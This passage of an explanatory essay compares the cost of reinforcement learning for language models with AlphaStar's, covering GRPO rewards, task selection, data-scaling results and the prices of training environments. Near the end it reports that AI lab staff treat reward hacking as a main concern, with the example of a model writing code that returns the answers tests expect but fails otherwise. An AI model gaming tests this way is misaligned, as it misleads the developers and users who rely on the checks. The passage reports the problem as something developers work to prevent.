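Language models are the strongest objection to the cost argument, because developers now use reinforcement learning to improve them at programming, mathematics and office work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reports that reinforcement learning worked best where a program can check the answer and led to less progress on tasks where the reward was hard to define.

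The update rule is closely related to AlphaStar's. A common version, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt a reward rᵢ, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In its simplest form, it changes the probability of attempt i in proportion to

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the group. This average takes the place of the value network's prediction. If three of eight attempts succeed, each success counts +0.625 and each failure −0.375. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

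The average of Aᵢ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so it is highest for tasks with a success rate of 50%. AlphaStar uses the same formula to match struggling agents with opponents of similar strength. *MintAct* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer, selected its training tasks on the same principle. It ran each candidate task eight times and preferred those with a success rate near 50%, which left about 3,000 tasks. Training used more than 200 copies of the computer environment at once.

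Pretraining makes these success rates possible. A model trained on a lot of code can repair some bugs before reinforcement learning begins, just as AlphaStar's imitation agents could win some games. Developers therefore don't need to collect a million demonstrations of each new task, though the earlier pretraining also cost money.

The additional training can be cheap. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), a run that taught a model to use programming tools took about 50 hours on four GPUs, and a run on simulated household tasks took 45. At $1 per GPU-hour, each would cost about $200. The largest companies train much bigger models on much harder tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimated that a single attempt at a demanding task produced about 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50 at Grok 4's price. Training involves hundreds of attempts at each task, and Mechanize expected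 the cost per task to reach a few thousand dollars within a year. Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits if customers believe that expensive ones are worthwhile.

### Which data are worth buying

AlphaStar's agents played a single game over and over. For language models, repeating the same tasks appears to be the least useful way to spend a budget. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task. They measured error as L = −log p, where p is the model's success rate on test tasks, and fitted the formula

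L = K D^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the amount of one kind of data, K is a constant, and L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of that kind. A larger α means extra data reduce the error faster. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-weight model on mathematics and programming tasks, and how doubling each kind of data changes the error above L∞.

| Kind of data | α | Reduction from doubling |
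|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of task. In one comparison, two runs used the same amount of computing but differed by 14 percentage points in success rate because they divided that computing differently among the three.

He and colleagues count an environment as new if its tools, rules or way of checking answers differ. The largest benefit came from new "worlds", such as a different software project or website (α = 0.44). A new bug in the same project hardly counted as a new environment (α = 0.07). By this standard, AlphaStar's agents trained in very few worlds, which may help explain why its designers didn't trust them on unfamiliar maps. The comparison is loose, because each new opponent in the league also changed the task.

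These experiments still used about two million attempts for each setting of environments and tasks, with eight attempts at each of 256,000 environment-task combinations. That is about 1/30 of the number of matches an AlphaStar agent played.

Companies therefore pay a lot for environments. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website on which a model can practise often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million, more than the TPUs for AlphaStar's final run would have cost at public prices. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

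Some environments are easier to produce. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 in which a program can check the answer, including multiplication, sorting and finding the shortest path. Developers can also have models generate new ones. A study by He and colleagues found that training began to deteriorate when artificial environments outnumbered real ones by more than about nine to one, or when artificial attempts outnumbered real ones by more than about 1.4 to one.

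A measure of success can also fail after developers have paid for it. In *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, was one of their main concerns. For example, a model might write a program that returns the answers the tests expect but fails on everything else. Developers have to revise the environment repeatedly to prevent this. AlphaStar's reward was much harder to cheat because an agent could get it only by winning the match.

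### How much of the barrier is cost?

The price of computing is a smaller barrier than one might expect from AlphaStar's $3.2 million. Ataraxos reached a superhuman level for a few thousand dollars, and small leagues run on one GPU. The method did not spread widely as the price fell, so price is probably not the main obstacle. It can still prevent a university group from repeating the full league, and it matters for wargames, where each new scenario might require another long run.

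Building simulators and tests is a larger cost, but companies can often pay it. They can hire programmers to copy a website or improve a wargame's software, and AI companies are spending heavily on such work. This work makes more tasks suitable for reinforcement learning.

Other obstacles are harder to remove with money. Nobody can build an accurate simulation of a patient whose response to a drug is still unknown, and more GPUs won't determine how a patient should weigh survival against side effects. Even a free copy of AlphaStar's entire training run would make little difference for tasks like these. The available data don't support exact percentages, but missing simulators and unclear rewards account for most of the barrier in the hospital case and a large part of it in the robot and wargame cases.
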